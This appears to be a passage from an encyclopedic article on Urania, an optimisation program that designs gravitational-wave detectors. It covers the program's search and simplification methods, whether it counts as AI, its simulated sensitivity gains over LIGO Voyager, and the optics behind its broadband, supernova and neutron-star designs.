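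Krenn and colleagues plotted the loss during this time for five of their best designs for 2,000 to 3,000 Hz, part of the range for signals from the aftermath of neutron-star mergers. The loss stayed almost flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The team compares these drops to phase transitions, such as the freezing of water, and believes that each one happened when Urania found a better strategy, which it then refined.

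That is plausible, because many optical techniques work only when several settings are right at once. A filter cavity, for example, helps little until its length, transmission and phase all suit the light that reaches it. But some of the drops could come from the penalty for excess power, if the plotted loss includes it. That penalty is shaped like a step, so almost all of it disappears at once when a design moves just below a power limit. Comparing the layouts before and after each drop would show which explanation is right.

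The jumps make it hard to know when to stop the search. A flat curve can mean a design is as good as it will get, or that the next drop has not come yet. The published designs are the best Urania found in the time it had, so a longer search might find better ones.

### Automatic simplification

The early searches produced designs that were very hard to read. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that they had no sense of symmetry and were "just a mess". At that stage the program could use thousands of parts and spread them over hundreds of kilometres. The later grids are much smaller, but even a 3×3 grid contains dozens of mirrors, many of which do nothing useful.

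Urania removes some of these parts itself. While the downhill searches are running, other processes draw designs from the pool, again favoring good ones, and try to delete parts at random. To test a mirror, the program sets its transmission to the highest or lowest permitted value. If the sensitivity hardly changes, the program keeps the new value and can delete the mirror or whatever lies hidden behind it. It tests the spaces between parts in a similar way. This process usually leaves only a few of the lasers and squeezed-light sources.

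The simplified design goes into the pool alongside the original, so later searches can start from either. Smaller designs are much faster to improve because each gradient needs fewer simulations and each simulation takes less time. When Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues ran a similar downhill method for five days on the same 256 processor cores, it completed about 2,200 steps per design on a grid with 169 settings and about 73,000 on one with 29.

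Testing parts one at a time can leave some unnecessary ones in place. If two mirrors cancel each other's effect, removing either one spoils the detector, so both appear essential even though the design would work without the pair.

### What people simplified by hand

The team simplified three of the designs further by hand to find out how they worked. They started with regions of the grid that contain laser light but hardly any signal compared with the arm cavities. Such a region only supplies light to the rest of the detector, so they replaced it with a laser of the same power and phase.

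They then shortened long cavities while raising their finesse. Finesse here is a property of the cavity, not the simulation program, and equals 2π divided by the share of light that leaves the cavity or is absorbed in each round trip. A resonance narrows as the length or the finesse increases, so a cavity one-tenth as long has a resonance of the same width if its finesse is ten times higher. For example, a 3 km cavity that loses 1 per cent of its light per round trip has a finesse of about 630 and a resonance 80 Hz wide. A 300 m cavity needs a finesse of about 6,300 for the same width, so it can lose only 0.1 per cent per round trip.

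A shorter cavity is easier to fit into an observatory, but it loses a larger share of its light to imperfect mirrors. If absorption and scattering remove 10 millionths of the light on each round trip, they account for 0.1 per cent of all the light that leaves the 3 km cavity and 1 per cent of what leaves the 300 m one. Very short cavities also have more thermal noise because the beam covers a smaller spot on each mirror, which is why the reworked designs have a 5 m minimum.

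Only a few parts in the grid have a phase that the program can adjust, so Urania often used short, low-finesse cavities to shift the phase of the light. To simplify the designs, the researchers replaced each of these cavities with a single mirror that has the required phase. After removing most of the settings, they ran the optimiser on the rest. They also accepted some loss of sensitivity in the neutron-star design in exchange for a simpler layout.

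Besides setting the task, people found suitable weights for the penalties by trial and error, picked the designs that seemed most promising and worked out the physics, which took months according to Quanta Magazine.

### Whether Urania is artificial intelligence

Krenn and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that they "demonstrate the application of artificial intelligence (AI)" to detector design. In the abstract they submitted to a 2024 workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they instead describe "an intelligent computational strategy". They also call Urania a "super-human algorithm" there, but still refer to "AI-driven design" at the end. Krenn (2025) used "AI-driven design" again for the detector work in *Towards an Artificial Muse for new ideas in Physics*, slides for a talk in Copenhagen.

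Urania gets all its physics from Finesse, and its only measure of a good detector is the loss. It is not a language model, contains no neural network and was not trained on data. Krenn told Max Planck Research (2024), the Max Planck Society's magazine, that his programs are "exploration algorithms". He avoids neural networks because he thinks they would have to learn from existing experiments, which would hardly lead to fundamentally new ideas. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues later showed that a network can also learn from random designs, which weakens that reason.

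The argument for calling Urania AI relies mainly on a broad definition of the term. Florian Marquardt, who directs the theory department at Krenn's former institute, argues in the same article that neural networks are only one method among many. In his view, AI methods all help people deal with complexity, which includes solving mathematical optimisation problems. Urania also resembles neural network training, since both adjust many numbers at once to reduce a loss. The ability of neural networks to approximate almost any function inspired the universal interferometer. Before Urania, Scientific American had already called THESEUS, the successor to Krenn's program MELVIN, an AI.

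The team's own comparison provides a strong argument against calling Urania AI. Krenn and colleagues also used gradient-based methods to tune the more than 50 settings of the optimised baseline, which they treat as a human design because people chose its topology. Both the baseline and Urania's designs therefore depend on numerical optimisation, and Urania differs mainly in searching a much larger space. Urania also learns very little. It keeps a pool of designs that can provide starting points for another frequency range, but it draws no general rules from them, whereas MELVIN, according to Max Planck Research, learned which combinations of parts were useful.

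Official definitions don't settle whether Urania counts as AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding guide to the EU's AI law, lists "search and optimisation methods" as AI techniques, but later excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up well-established optimisation methods. Urania combines a method from 1970 with a new way of choosing where to start, so it could fit either description.

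Urania can reasonably be called AI in the older, broad sense of the term, which includes search programs. But "numerical optimisation" is more informative, especially now that most people associate AI with language models. Klimesch and Krenn use both descriptions in their talk abstract, *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, where they write of "AI-based methods" and define the task as a search for optima among possible hardware configurations.

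The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light reports that Urania's designs contain many techniques that physicists already knew. A language model might have copied these from its training text, but Urania had no literature to copy from. People gave it the parts that the techniques need, including squeezed-light sources and Faraday isolators, and it calculated how to arrange them. Because it works by calculation, it outputs only a list of settings and cannot explain why they work.

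## How much more sensitive the designs are in simulation

Krenn and colleagues compared Urania's designs with the original LIGO Voyager and with the optimised baseline, the version of Voyager they re-tuned for each frequency range. Voyager's designers wanted a detector that works well over a broad range, so a design made only for high frequencies could beat the original there without any new idea. If a design also beats the re-tuned version, the team argues, the advantage must come from its topology rather than from better settings.

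The argument depends on how well the team tuned the baseline, because a poorly tuned baseline would make Urania's designs look better than they are. Gradient-based tuning can get stuck at a local minimum, but a large error seems unlikely because the baseline's 50 or so settings are much easier to tune than the 187 of even a small grid. A lead of a few per cent would be less convincing than a large one, since a small tuning error could account for it.

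The baseline is also only one of the layouts physicists have proposed. Others include a 2023 design by Zhang and colleagues for detecting the aftermath of neutron-star mergers. The preprint cites that design but does not include it in the comparison, so the results don't show that the AI designs are more sensitive than every human proposal.

### The four frequency ranges

The broadband target, 20 to 5,000 Hz, covers mergers of two black holes and is close to what LIGO and Voyager are meant to do.

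The range from 10 to 30 Hz is for detecting mergers of black holes left behind by the earliest stars. These mergers are so far away that the expansion of the universe has stretched their waves to low frequencies. Astronomers could use them to measure the Hubble constant, the present rate of that expansion. The wave gives the distance to the merger, and galaxies in the same part of the sky indicate how fast the region is receding. Astronomers call such mergers dark sirens, because no flash of light shows which galaxy they came from.

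The designs for 200 to 1,000 Hz are meant to detect gravitational waves from supernovae. No detector has registered these waves, and theorists are still working out what the signal should look like.

The range from 800 to 3,000 Hz covers the last moments of neutron-star mergers and their aftermath. The merged object can vibrate briefly before it settles or collapses, at a frequency that depends on how strongly its matter resists compression. Measuring this vibration could show whether the matter breaks down into quark-gluon plasma, in which quarks are no longer bound into protons and neutrons. The signal is expected to peak above the frequencies where LIGO is most sensitive.

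### The largest gains

The preprint of December 2023 gives the largest improvement found for each target:

| Target | Frequency range | Largest gain over the optimised baseline | Largest gain over the original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Neutron-star mergers and their aftermath | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 | 9.0 |

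A gain of 4.2 means that the design's noise, expressed as a strain, is 4.2 times lower than that of the detector it is compared with. Each number is the largest gain at any single frequency, so the two numbers in the same row may be for different frequencies.

The low-frequency design has the largest gain over the original Voyager but the smallest over the re-tuned baseline. At the frequency where it is 9.5 times as sensitive as the original, it is at most 2.2 times as sensitive as the baseline. Re-tuning Voyager must therefore make it at least 4.3 times as sensitive at that frequency, which is more than the new topology adds. For the other three targets, the new topology matters more than re-tuning. Re-tuning contributes a factor of at most 1.7 at the frequencies where those designs most outperform the baseline.

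Most of the broadband improvement is at low frequencies. This would help the detector observe heavy black holes and register neutron stars earlier in their approach to each other. The signal from two typical neutron stars reaches 20 Hz more than two and a half minutes before they merge, and 30 Hz less than a minute before. The extra time could let astronomers point telescopes at the right part of the sky before the collision.

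These gains leave out thermal noise, which matters most at low frequencies. Caltech Experimental Gravity's web page, however, lists thermal noise in the mirror coatings as included and laser fluctuations as left out. The preprint is more reliable on this point because it specifies the noise sources next to the curves.

### Average gains

A detector needs low noise over the whole range of a signal, so the average gain in sensitivity is more useful than the largest one. Krenn and colleagues report the average gain for two targets. Their best supernova design is on average 1.6 times as sensitive as the baseline, and its largest gain is 4.0 times. For the aftermath of neutron-star mergers, the average gain is 4.1 times and the largest is 5.3 times.

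Much of the supernova design's advantage therefore comes from part of its range. With an average over logarithms, as in Urania's score, a design four times as sensitive in one third of the range and no better in the rest would also average 1.6. The neutron-star design is the stronger result because its gain is close to its maximum over most of its range.

### From sensitivity to the number of events

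Whether a detector registers an event depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, ρ. The standard formula, which Caltech Experimental Gravity gives on its page, is

ρ² = 4 ∫ |h(f)|² / S(f) df

Here h(f) is the strength of the wave at each frequency and S(f) is the square of the strain sensitivity. If a design lowers the strain noise by a factor of g at every frequency, S falls by a factor of g² and ρ becomes g times larger. The detector's reach also becomes g times larger, and the expected number of events g³ times larger.

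By this cube law, an average gain of 4.1 means about 69 times as many events (4.1³), close to the preprint's figure of 68.7. For supernovae, a gain of 1.6 would mean 4.1 times as many events, but the preprint gives 3.8, which implies that the gain was about 1.56 before rounding.

Later accounts give a lower figure for the best design. In their abstract for the 2024 NeurIPS workshop, Krenn and colleagues write that the observable volume grows "by up to 50-fold". Kuthunur (2025) also gives a factor of 50 in *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, her report on the version published in Physical Review X that April. This corresponds to an average gain of about 3.7 instead of 4.1. The supernova result did not change noticeably. Kuthunur reports a gain of 1.6 and potentially four times as many events.

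The largest gains can mislead. By the same law, the broadband design's gain of 4.2 would give 74 times the volume, but Caltech Experimental Gravity gives only 2 to 5 times for black-hole mergers, depending on the design, which corresponds to an average gain of 1.3 to 1.7. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light said in a press statement that the results could improve "the range of detectable signals by more than an order of magnitude". This is correct for volume but too high if "range" means distance, since no design in the preprint is ten times as sensitive as even the original Voyager at any frequency.

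Cubing the average gain only approximates the increase in detected events, because both the gain and the signal vary with frequency. For the earlier example of a design that is four times as sensitive in one third of its range, the cube of the average gives four times as many events, whatever the signal. But if the signal contributes equally to ρ² across the range, ρ² rises sixfold, the distance by a factor of 2.4 and the number of events by a factor of about 15. If the signal lies entirely in the other two thirds, the number of events doesn't change. The benefit for supernovae therefore depends on how their signal is distributed across frequencies, and nobody has yet observed that signal.

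The law assumes that sources are evenly spread, which is reasonable for neutron-star mergers because detectors can pick them up from millions of light years away. Supernova waves are much weaker, and present detectors would probably pick up a typical one only in or near our own galaxy. At that scale, stars are concentrated in a few galaxies with almost empty space between them, so reaching 1.6 times as far could add a whole galaxy or hardly any stars.

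For very distant black holes, the relationship between distance and volume is no longer simple because the universe is expanding. Krenn and colleagues therefore calculated directly how far away each detector could register a merger of two equally heavy black holes. The broadband design reaches further than Voyager mainly for black holes below about 70 times the mass of the Sun. The design for 10 to 30 Hz extends the reach for heavier ones, which merge at lower frequencies.

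A large relative increase does not necessarily mean many detections. If the re-tuned Voyager detected the aftermath of one neutron-star merger every 70 years, a 69-fold increase would mean about one a year. That would still be a major change, because physicists could study a signal they might otherwise never see.

### Why Adhikari speaks of 10 to 15 per cent

Adhikari gave a much smaller number in an interview with Quanta Magazine. If the program's ideas had been available when LIGO was being built, he said, there would have been "something like 10 or 15% better LIGO sensitivity all along". By the cube law, LIGO would then have detected 33 to 52 per cent more events.

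The two sets of numbers measure different things. Adhikari was talking about what the existing LIGO could have gained from the program's ideas, after describing a design with an extra three-kilometre ring for the light. The factors of 2.2 to 5.3 compare complete new layouts with a future detector, at the layouts' best frequencies and without thermal noise.

Other noise probably explains much of the difference, although the article does not give the calculation behind Adhikari's estimate. If quantum noise makes up a third of a detector's total noise power, halving the quantum noise, expressed as a strain, cuts its power to a quarter and the total noise power to 75 per cent of its original value. The detector becomes only 15 per cent more sensitive. A fivefold reduction in quantum noise would improve sensitivity by just 21 per cent, because the other noise stays the same.

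Adhikari's figure is therefore a better estimate of how much a new optical idea might improve an existing observatory. The larger factors apply to a detector in which quantum noise dominates because engineers have already reduced the other noise.

### The Detector Zoo

Krenn and colleagues published the designs that beat the optimised baseline in an online collection, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo. The number of designs in it is unclear. The preprint's main text repeatedly gives 50, but the breakdown by target adds up to 59:

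| Target | Designs |
|---|---|
| Broadband | 7 |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10 |
| Supernovae | 3 |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 39 |
| Total | 59 |

The caption of the preprint's overview figure also gives 59, which is consistent with the "more than 50" in its abstract. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light and Kuthunur both give 50 for the published version. "About 50" is close enough for most purposes, but two thirds of the 59 are for a single target.

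The number of different ideas is probably smaller than the number of designs. The team varied the starting point, the placement of the readout and the limits on path lengths between searches, and included thermal and seismic noise in only some of them. Two entries may therefore be variations on the same technique, and their gains are not always directly comparable. A design only had to beat the baseline to qualify, so the collection includes small improvements as well as large ones.

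The overview figure plots each design's average gain, and the cube of that gain, against its complexity, which the team defines as the number of settings that still matter after simplification. Some of the simplest designs beat the baseline in simulation even though, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity, they have fewer optical parts than LIGO.

The figure also includes the three designs that the team simplified by hand, one each for the broadband, supernova and neutron-star targets. Krenn and colleagues gave up a factor of two in sensitivity to simplify the neutron-star layout. If the loss is even across the range, the average gain falls from 4.1 in Urania's original layout to about 2, and the increase in events falls from 69-fold to about ninefold. Caltech Experimental Gravity writes that the simplified designs keep most of the improvement, but this is doubtful for the neutron-star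 design.

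## The side-pumped layout and the broadband design

The transducer is the part of a detector that turns a gravitational wave into a light signal. Most of the designs that Krenn and colleagues examined use the same unusual transducer, in which two lasers feed the arms separately and a beamsplitter at the corner of the L links the arms. The broadband design, the team's simplified design for 20 to 5,000 Hz, adds a readout that cancels most of the radiation-pressure noise.

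### Two lasers and a corner beamsplitter

LIGO has one laser, and a beamsplitter divides its light equally between the arms. In the side-pumped layout, each arm has its own laser. The arms are still cavities, with a nearly perfect mirror at one end and a more transparent one at the other. The laser light enters through the nearly perfect mirror and leaves through the more transparent one, towards the beamsplitter at the corner. The beamsplitter reflects most of the light from each arm into the other. The rest passes straight through, in a different direction for each arm, so the transducer has two outputs.

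The lasers are 180° out of phase, which gives the main beams in the two arms opposite signs. The signal in each arm is proportional to the main beam multiplied by the change in the arm's length. At a moment when a gravitational wave is lengthening one arm and shortening the other, the signs are:

| | Longer arm | Shorter arm |
|---|---|---|
| Main beam | + | − |
| Change in length | + | − |
| Signal | + | + |

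The main beams therefore leave with opposite signs, but the signals leave with the same sign.

In the broadband design, a mirror seals one of the outputs and sends its light back to the corner beamsplitter. The beamsplitter transmits only 4.8 per cent of the returning light and reflects about 95 per cent towards the open output, where it meets the light from the other arm. If the sealing mirror is at the right distance, the main beams cancel there and the signals add, so the open output works like LIGO's dark port.

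The design uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs one 152-watt laser. Krenn and colleagues attribute the lower power to the side pumping, but it probably also depends on mirror quality. Lasers have to replace all the light a detector loses, whichever end they shine into. Voyager's 152 watts maintain a combined 6 megawatts or so in its two arms, which means they can replace a loss of 25 millionths per round trip. If the broadband design's arms hold 3.5 megawatts each, the most the search allowed, its 72 watts can replace a loss of only about 10 millionths. Two mirrors lose that much if each loses 5 millionths, the lowest loss the search allowed.

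### One mirror in place of two

In Voyager, the main light and the signal leave the central beamsplitter on different sides, so each needs its own recycling mirror. In the side-pumped layout, both travel from arm to arm via the corner, and the corner beamsplitter returns both. It transmits 4.8 per cent of the light, compared with 4.9 per cent for Voyager's power-recycling mirror and 4.6 per cent for its signal-recycling mirror.

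The same reflection can have opposite effects on the main light and the signal. When light from one arm enters the other, the main beam joins a main beam of opposite sign, while the signal joins a signal of the same sign. Distances chosen to build up the main light therefore make the signal partly cancel and leave the arms sooner. This helps because a detector needs as much main light as possible, but a signal that stays in the arms too long narrows the detector's bandwidth.

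Sharing a mirror also makes the detector simpler to control. Operators of a detector like Voyager have to hold five lengths steady to within a small fraction of a wavelength: the average length of the arms, the difference between them, the difference between the short paths that join the arms to the beamsplitter, and the lengths of the power-recycling and signal-recycling cavities. With one recycling mirror, the last two become a single length, so Krenn and colleagues count one fewer quantity to control than in a Michelson interferometer. But the two lasers have to stay 180° out of phase, which might be difficult with current technology.

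### Earlier layouts of this kind

Ronald Drever, one of LIGO's founders, proposed a related layout called synchronous recycling in the early 1980s. Buonanno and Chen, in *Signal recycled laser-interferometer gravitational-wave detectors as optical springs*, describe it as the first idea for a narrow-band detector. Light spends half a period of the gravitational wave in one arm and then moves to the other. By then the wave has reversed, so the light is again in the arm that is getting longer, and the effect accumulates. However, such a detector measures the mirrors' speed and responds weakly to slow changes. Urania's transducer also passes light between the arms, but each arm has its own cavity, and the response is that of a Michelson interferometer.

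A second related design is the zero-area Sagnac interferometer, in which two beams travel in opposite directions around a path that folds back on itself so that it encloses no area. Krenn and colleagues note that their transducer would resemble this layout if a single laser, split near the corner, replaced the two separate ones. Urania's design would still have its readout behind one of the mirrors that steer the beams, rather than at the unused side of the input beamsplitter as in a Sagnac detector.

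The closest precedent appeared in May 2023, seven months before the preprint. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Gravitational-Wave Detector for Postmerger Neutron Stars*, proposed an L-shaped cavity with a nearly perfect mirror at the end of each arm and a partly transparent one at the corner. Two lasers shine in through the corner mirror from different directions, which keeps the power in the arms equal. When one arm lengthens and the other shortens, the strength of the response is proportional to

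√T / |e^(2iΩτ) + √R|

T and R are the corner mirror's transmission and reflectivity, and τ is the time light takes to travel along an arm once. The response is largest when e^(2iΩτ) equals −1, at a frequency of c/4L. The team chose 25 km arms, which put this peak at 3,000 Hz, where the signal from the aftermath of a neutron-star merger is strong. At that frequency, the response is 4/T times that of a conventional detector with the same mirrors, or about 290 times for the team's 1.4 per cent transmission. In simulations that included other noise, the signal-to-noise ratio was 1.7 to 4 times that of other planned detectors.

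With LIGO's 4 km arms, the peak would be near 18,700 Hz, far too high to be useful. Urania's layout avoids this by adding a mirror to each arm near the corner, which restores a strong response at low frequencies. It also moves the lasers to the other ends of the arms and seals one output. Zhang and colleagues suggested a second beamsplitter instead, which lets one laser feed the cavity from both directions and sends the wanted signal to a single output.

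Later work on the L-shaped cavity suggests that such layouts make some control problems easier and others harder. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Sensing and control scheme for the inteferometer configuration with an L-shaped resonator*, found that this layout also has one fewer length to control. In their simulation, one combination of lengths can drift by millimetres without changing the readout. But LIGO's method for measuring the length of the signal-recycling cavity doesn't work in this layout, so they had to add an auxiliary laser at the dark port. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Merging L-shaped resonator with Michelson configuration for kilohertz gravitational-wave detection*, proposed putting L-shaped cavities into the arms of a Michelson interferometer, which would preserve the established control scheme.

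To test how much the transducer matters, Krenn and colleagues also replaced the one in the broadband design with Voyager's and found the same optical response. This suggests that most of the broadband design's extra sensitivity comes from what happens to the light after it leaves the arms, though the side-pumped layout may save laser power and simplify control.

### The path to the readout

Faraday isolators direct the signal from the open output to a 3 km filter cavity and then to a homodyne readout. Squeezed light (10 dB) enters through the dark port, as it does in LIGO.

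Voyager also has a filter cavity, which is 300 m long and acts on the squeezed light before it enters the interferometer. The cavity in the broadband design acts on the light that comes out, so the design can also use a second kind of squeezing, which the arms produce.

### Ponderomotive squeezing

Light that reflects from a movable mirror carries a copy of its amplitude fluctuations in its phase. Physicists call the result ponderomotive squeezing. Kimble and colleagues describe it with two equations, given here without the phase delays that don't affect the noise:

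b₁ = a₁

b₂ = a₂ − K a₁ + √(2K) h/h_SQL

The fluctuations a₁ (amplitude) and a₂ (phase) enter through the dark port, and b₁ and b₂ are the corresponding parts of the light that leaves. K is the same as in the quantum-noise formula, and h is the strain of the gravitational wave. The signal appears only in the phase, b₂, which also contains the radiation-pressure noise, −K a₁.

If K = 10, the noise power in the phase is 1 + K², or 101 times that of ordinary vacuum. But nearly all of this noise is a copy of a₁, which is also present in the amplitude, so a suitable mixture of amplitude and phase cancels most of it. The quietest mixture has about a hundredth of the noise power of ordinary vacuum, which is 20 dB of squeezing without a squeezed-light source.

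Many of Urania's designs use this effect to improve sensitivity at low frequencies. Some produce it in the arms, as the broadband design does, and others in separate cavities with very light mirrors.

### Variational readout

To benefit from the squeezing, the detector has to measure a mixture that still contains the signal. Adding K times the amplitude to the phase gives

b₂ + K b₁ = a₂ + √(2K) h/h_SQL

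The two copies of a₁ cancel, and the signal remains. Without losses, only shot noise is left:

S = h_SQL² / 2K

For K = 10, the noise power is 0.05 h_SQL². A conventional readout, which measures only the phase, gives 5.05 h_SQL². The strain noise is the square root of the noise power, so it is a factor of ten lower than with the conventional readout.

The next table compares this method with squeezed light, assuming 10 dB of squeezing and no losses. The values are noise powers in units of h_SQL² at the frequency in question:

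| Method | K = 10 | K = 1 | K = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional readout | 5.05 | 1.00 | 5.05 |
| Squeezed light through an input filter cavity | 0.505 | 0.10 | 0.505 |
| Variational readout | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Variational readout with squeezed light | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Variational readout helps most at low frequencies, where K is large. In Kimble and colleagues' example interferometer, K reaches 10 at about 41 Hz. At high frequencies there is hardly any radiation-pressure noise to remove, and nearly all the benefit comes from the squeezed light. This fits the broadband design, which improves on Voyager mostly at low frequencies.

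The right mixture depends on K and therefore on frequency. At K = 10 it contains ten parts amplitude to one part phase, while at K = 0.1 it is almost entirely phase. Sergey Vyatchanin, Andrey Matsko and Elena Zubova devised the method in the early 1990s, but they had no practical way to vary the mixture with frequency. They proposed varying it over time instead, which is poorly suited to gravitational waves because nobody knows when a wave will arrive or what it will look like.

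In 2000, Kimble and colleagues, including Vyatchanin and Matsko, showed that filter cavities at the output solve this problem. The cavities rotate amplitude into phase by a different angle at each frequency, so a homodyne readout with a fixed setting measures the right mixture at every frequency. Their version needs two cavities, while the broadband design has one. The two cavities would preferably be 4 km long and installed beside the arms, because light in a longer cavity hits the mirrors less often and so loses less power.

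Losses are a greater problem here than with a conventional readout because, at K = 10, the mixture contains only about a tenth of the signal's amplitude. The ordinary vacuum that replaces lost light therefore adds more noise relative to the signal. A loss of 1 per cent doubles the noise power of variational readout without squeezed light, from 0.05 to 0.10 h_SQL². With the 5 per cent loss that Voyager's designers assume at the readout, it would be about 0.3, still far below the conventional readout's 5.05. The phase of the readout must also be accurate to about a hundredth of a radian.

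### Evidence that the broadband design works this way

Krenn and colleagues identified variational readout from the behaviour of the simulated detector. With a conventional readout, halving the frequency multiplies the noise power by about 16 at low frequencies, because K and h_SQL² each quadruple. With variational readout, the larger K offsets the larger h_SQL², and the noise levels off. The broadband design's quantum noise levels off in this way, and its response to a gravitational wave falls to zero as the frequency approaches zero. Variational readout also explains the falling response, because the best mixture at very low frequencies is almost pure amplitude, which contains no signal.

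A detector that measures the mirrors' speed would also show both features. But when the team removed the readout optics, the detector responded like a Michelson interferometer, so the arms themselves do not measure speed. The team also simulated a weak laser beam entering the dark port and varied its amplitude and phase. The amplitude variations hardly reached the readout at any frequency, which is what variational readout is meant to achieve.

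Caltech Experimental Gravity's web page instead attributes the improvement to an internal form of signal recycling that offsets the arm cavities' frequency-dependent delays and so widens the detector's bandwidth. The preprint's explanation is more convincing, because a wider bandwidth would mainly help at high frequencies and the page includes no comparable test.

Part of the broadband design's advantage over the optimised Voyager baseline comes from variational readout, a method that physicists had already worked out for LIGO-type detectors. The baseline has Voyager's layout, which does not include this method. A comparison with Voyager plus an output filter cavity would show how much Urania added to it.

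### The optical spring

The broadband design differs from the original variational readout only in that a Faraday isolator sends a small part of the light in the filter cavity back to the interferometer, where it creates an optical spring.

An optical spring is a spring-like force that light exerts on a mirror in a cavity. When the mirror moves, the amount of light in the cavity changes, and so does the light's pressure on the mirror. Buonanno and Chen showed that a signal-recycling mirror can produce this effect in a LIGO-type detector, because it returns light that carries information about the arm mirrors' motion.

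A force F at frequency Ω/2π moves a free mirror of mass m by a distance of F/(mΩ²). With a spring of stiffness k, the distance becomes

x = F / |k − mΩ²|

Near the frequency where mΩ² equals k, a small force produces a large motion, so the mirror responds more strongly to a gravitational wave, while the quantum noise at the output grows much less. A 200 kg mirror would resonate at 30 Hz if the light provided a stiffness of about 7 million newtons per metre. The spring can also make the mirror's motion unstable, so Buonanno and Chen added a feedback system to their design and found that it would not reduce the detector's sensitivity.

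The spring in the broadband design is weak. Krenn and colleagues found that, counting only quantum noise, the spring makes the detector 1.4 times as sensitive at 30 Hz as it would be if no light returned from the filter cavity.

Optical springs have also been demonstrated in experiments. *Double optical spring enhancement for gravitational wave detectors* (2008) credits Kentaro Somiya and colleagues with one demonstration, and *Observation of an Optical Spring in a Robustly Controlled Signal-Recycled Michelson Interferometer* (2025) reports another.

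### The "three-kilometer-long ring"

Quanta Magazine describes a design with an extra "three-kilometer-long ring" between the main interferometer and the detector. The article doesn't name the design, but it is almost certainly the broadband one, because its filter cavity has the right length and position, while those in the simplified supernova and neutron-star designs are only 700 m and 100 m long. According to Quanta, the light circulates in the ring before it leaves the arms, but in the preprint it reaches the cavity after leaving them, and only a small part goes back.

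The article also says that the program was probably using theoretical principles that Russian physicists had identified decades ago to reduce quantum noise. This description fits variational readout, which Vyatchanin and colleagues devised, and ponderomotive squeezing, which Kimble and colleagues trace to Vladimir Braginsky and Anatoly Manukin. Quanta adds that no one had pursued these ideas experimentally. Those ideas cannot include the optical spring, which experimenters had demonstrated by 2008.

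Adhikari told the magazine that "we really needed the AI" to think so far outside the accepted solution. But 23 years before the preprint, a group that included physicists at Caltech, his own university, had analysed variational readout for a future LIGO, with squeezed light and kilometre-long filter cavities at the output. Their scheme lacked the side-pumped arms and the light that returns from the filter cavity to form a spring.

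## The supernova and neutron-star designs

Krenn and colleagues' simplified designs for detecting supernovae and the aftermath of neutron-star mergers each have a short cavity outside the arms. The cavity's mirrors weigh 10 grams, compared with 200 kg for Voyager's arm mirrors. Both designs use light pressure to move these mirrors, which amplifies the signal before the readout. In a conventional detector, light pressure on the mirrors is mainly a source of noise.

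### How a lightweight mirror amplifies a signal

The signal is far too weak to push a mirror on its own, so it has to arrive together with a strong carrier beam. If the carrier has amplitude E and the signal has amplitude s, the power of the combined beam is proportional to

E² + 2Es cos θ + s²

where θ is the phase between them. Suppose s is a millionth of E. The signal alone has a million-millionth of the carrier's power, but combined with the carrier it changes the total power by up to two millionths.

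At θ = 90° the middle term is zero and the signal exerts almost no push. Light coming straight from the arms has θ = 90° because a change in arm length alters the carrier's phase, not its power. The detector therefore first has to shift the signal relative to the carrier, for example with a cavity held slightly off resonance.

The changing power then pushes the mirror back and forth, and the mirror's motion changes the phase of the light it reflects. For the same push, a 10 g mirror moves 20,000 times as far as a 200 kg one. If the power changes by 1 milliwatt at 500 Hz, the 10 g mirror moves by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ m and the 200 kg mirror by 3 × 10⁻²¹ m. The lighter mirror's motion is 17 times the change in arm length from a strong gravitational wave. With enough carrier power, the new phase signal is larger than the signal that caused it.

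A group that included Adhikari had already designed an amplifier that works this way. Bai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2019), in *A phase-sensitive optomechanical amplifier for quantum noise reduction in laser interferometers*, proposed placing it between Voyager's output and its readout. A beamsplitter combines the signal with a separate 220-watt pump beam and divides the light between two triangular ring cavities with 30 g mirrors. A second beamsplitter recombines the light, so that the amplified signal leaves on one side and the pump on the other. The signal's amplitude grows by a factor of about

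G = (0.01/T) × (30 g/m) × (P/40 kW) × (1,500 Hz/f)²

T is the transmission of each ring's input mirror, m is the mass of a movable mirror, P is the power circulating in each ring, and f is the signal's frequency. With 10 g mirrors and the formula's reference values for T and P, the gain is 27 at 500 Hz, 3 at 1,500 Hz, and less than 1 at 3,000 Hz.

The amplifier strengthens one of the light's two components and weakens the other. If the pump's phase drifts by a quarter of a cycle, the signal becomes weaker instead of stronger, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity's project web page, *Phase-Sensitive Optomechanical Amplifier (PSOMA)*. Experimenters have started to work on the principle at small scale. A conference abstract, *An optomechanical lock-in amplifier with intracavity radiation pressure mediated gain*, describes a tabletop cavity in which a pump beam and a weak probe beam together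 drive a silicon resonator weighing about a gram.

### Why it helps to amplify before the readout

Suppose the beam that leaves the interferometer has noise power N relative to the signal, in units where ordinary vacuum has a noise power of 1. The readout optics then lose a fraction ε of the light, and ordinary vacuum replaces it. The signal power falls to 1 − ε of its former value, and the noise power becomes (1 − ε)N + ε. Relative to the signal, the noise power is

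N + ε/(1 − ε)

An amplifier in front of the readout multiplies the amplitude of both the signal and the existing noise by G, but it does not affect the vacuum that enters later. The noise power relative to the signal is then

N + ε/[G²(1 − ε)]

With 10 dB of squeezing, N is 0.1. Bai and colleagues expected Voyager's readout to lose perhaps 10 per cent of the light, which would bring the total noise to 0.21 without an amplifier. A gain of 3 reduces the total to 0.112, and a gain of 10 reduces it to 0.101. A gain of 3 therefore lowers the strain noise by 27 per cent. Even an unlimited gain would lower it by only 31 per cent, because the amplifier can't remove noise that is already in the beam.

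For Voyager, Bai and colleagues calculated a modest improvement, mostly between 50 and 500 Hz. Their amplifier adds some noise, mainly because its ring cavities lose light. Urania's designs beat the baseline by so much that they probably do more than protect the signal from losses at the readout.

### The supernova design

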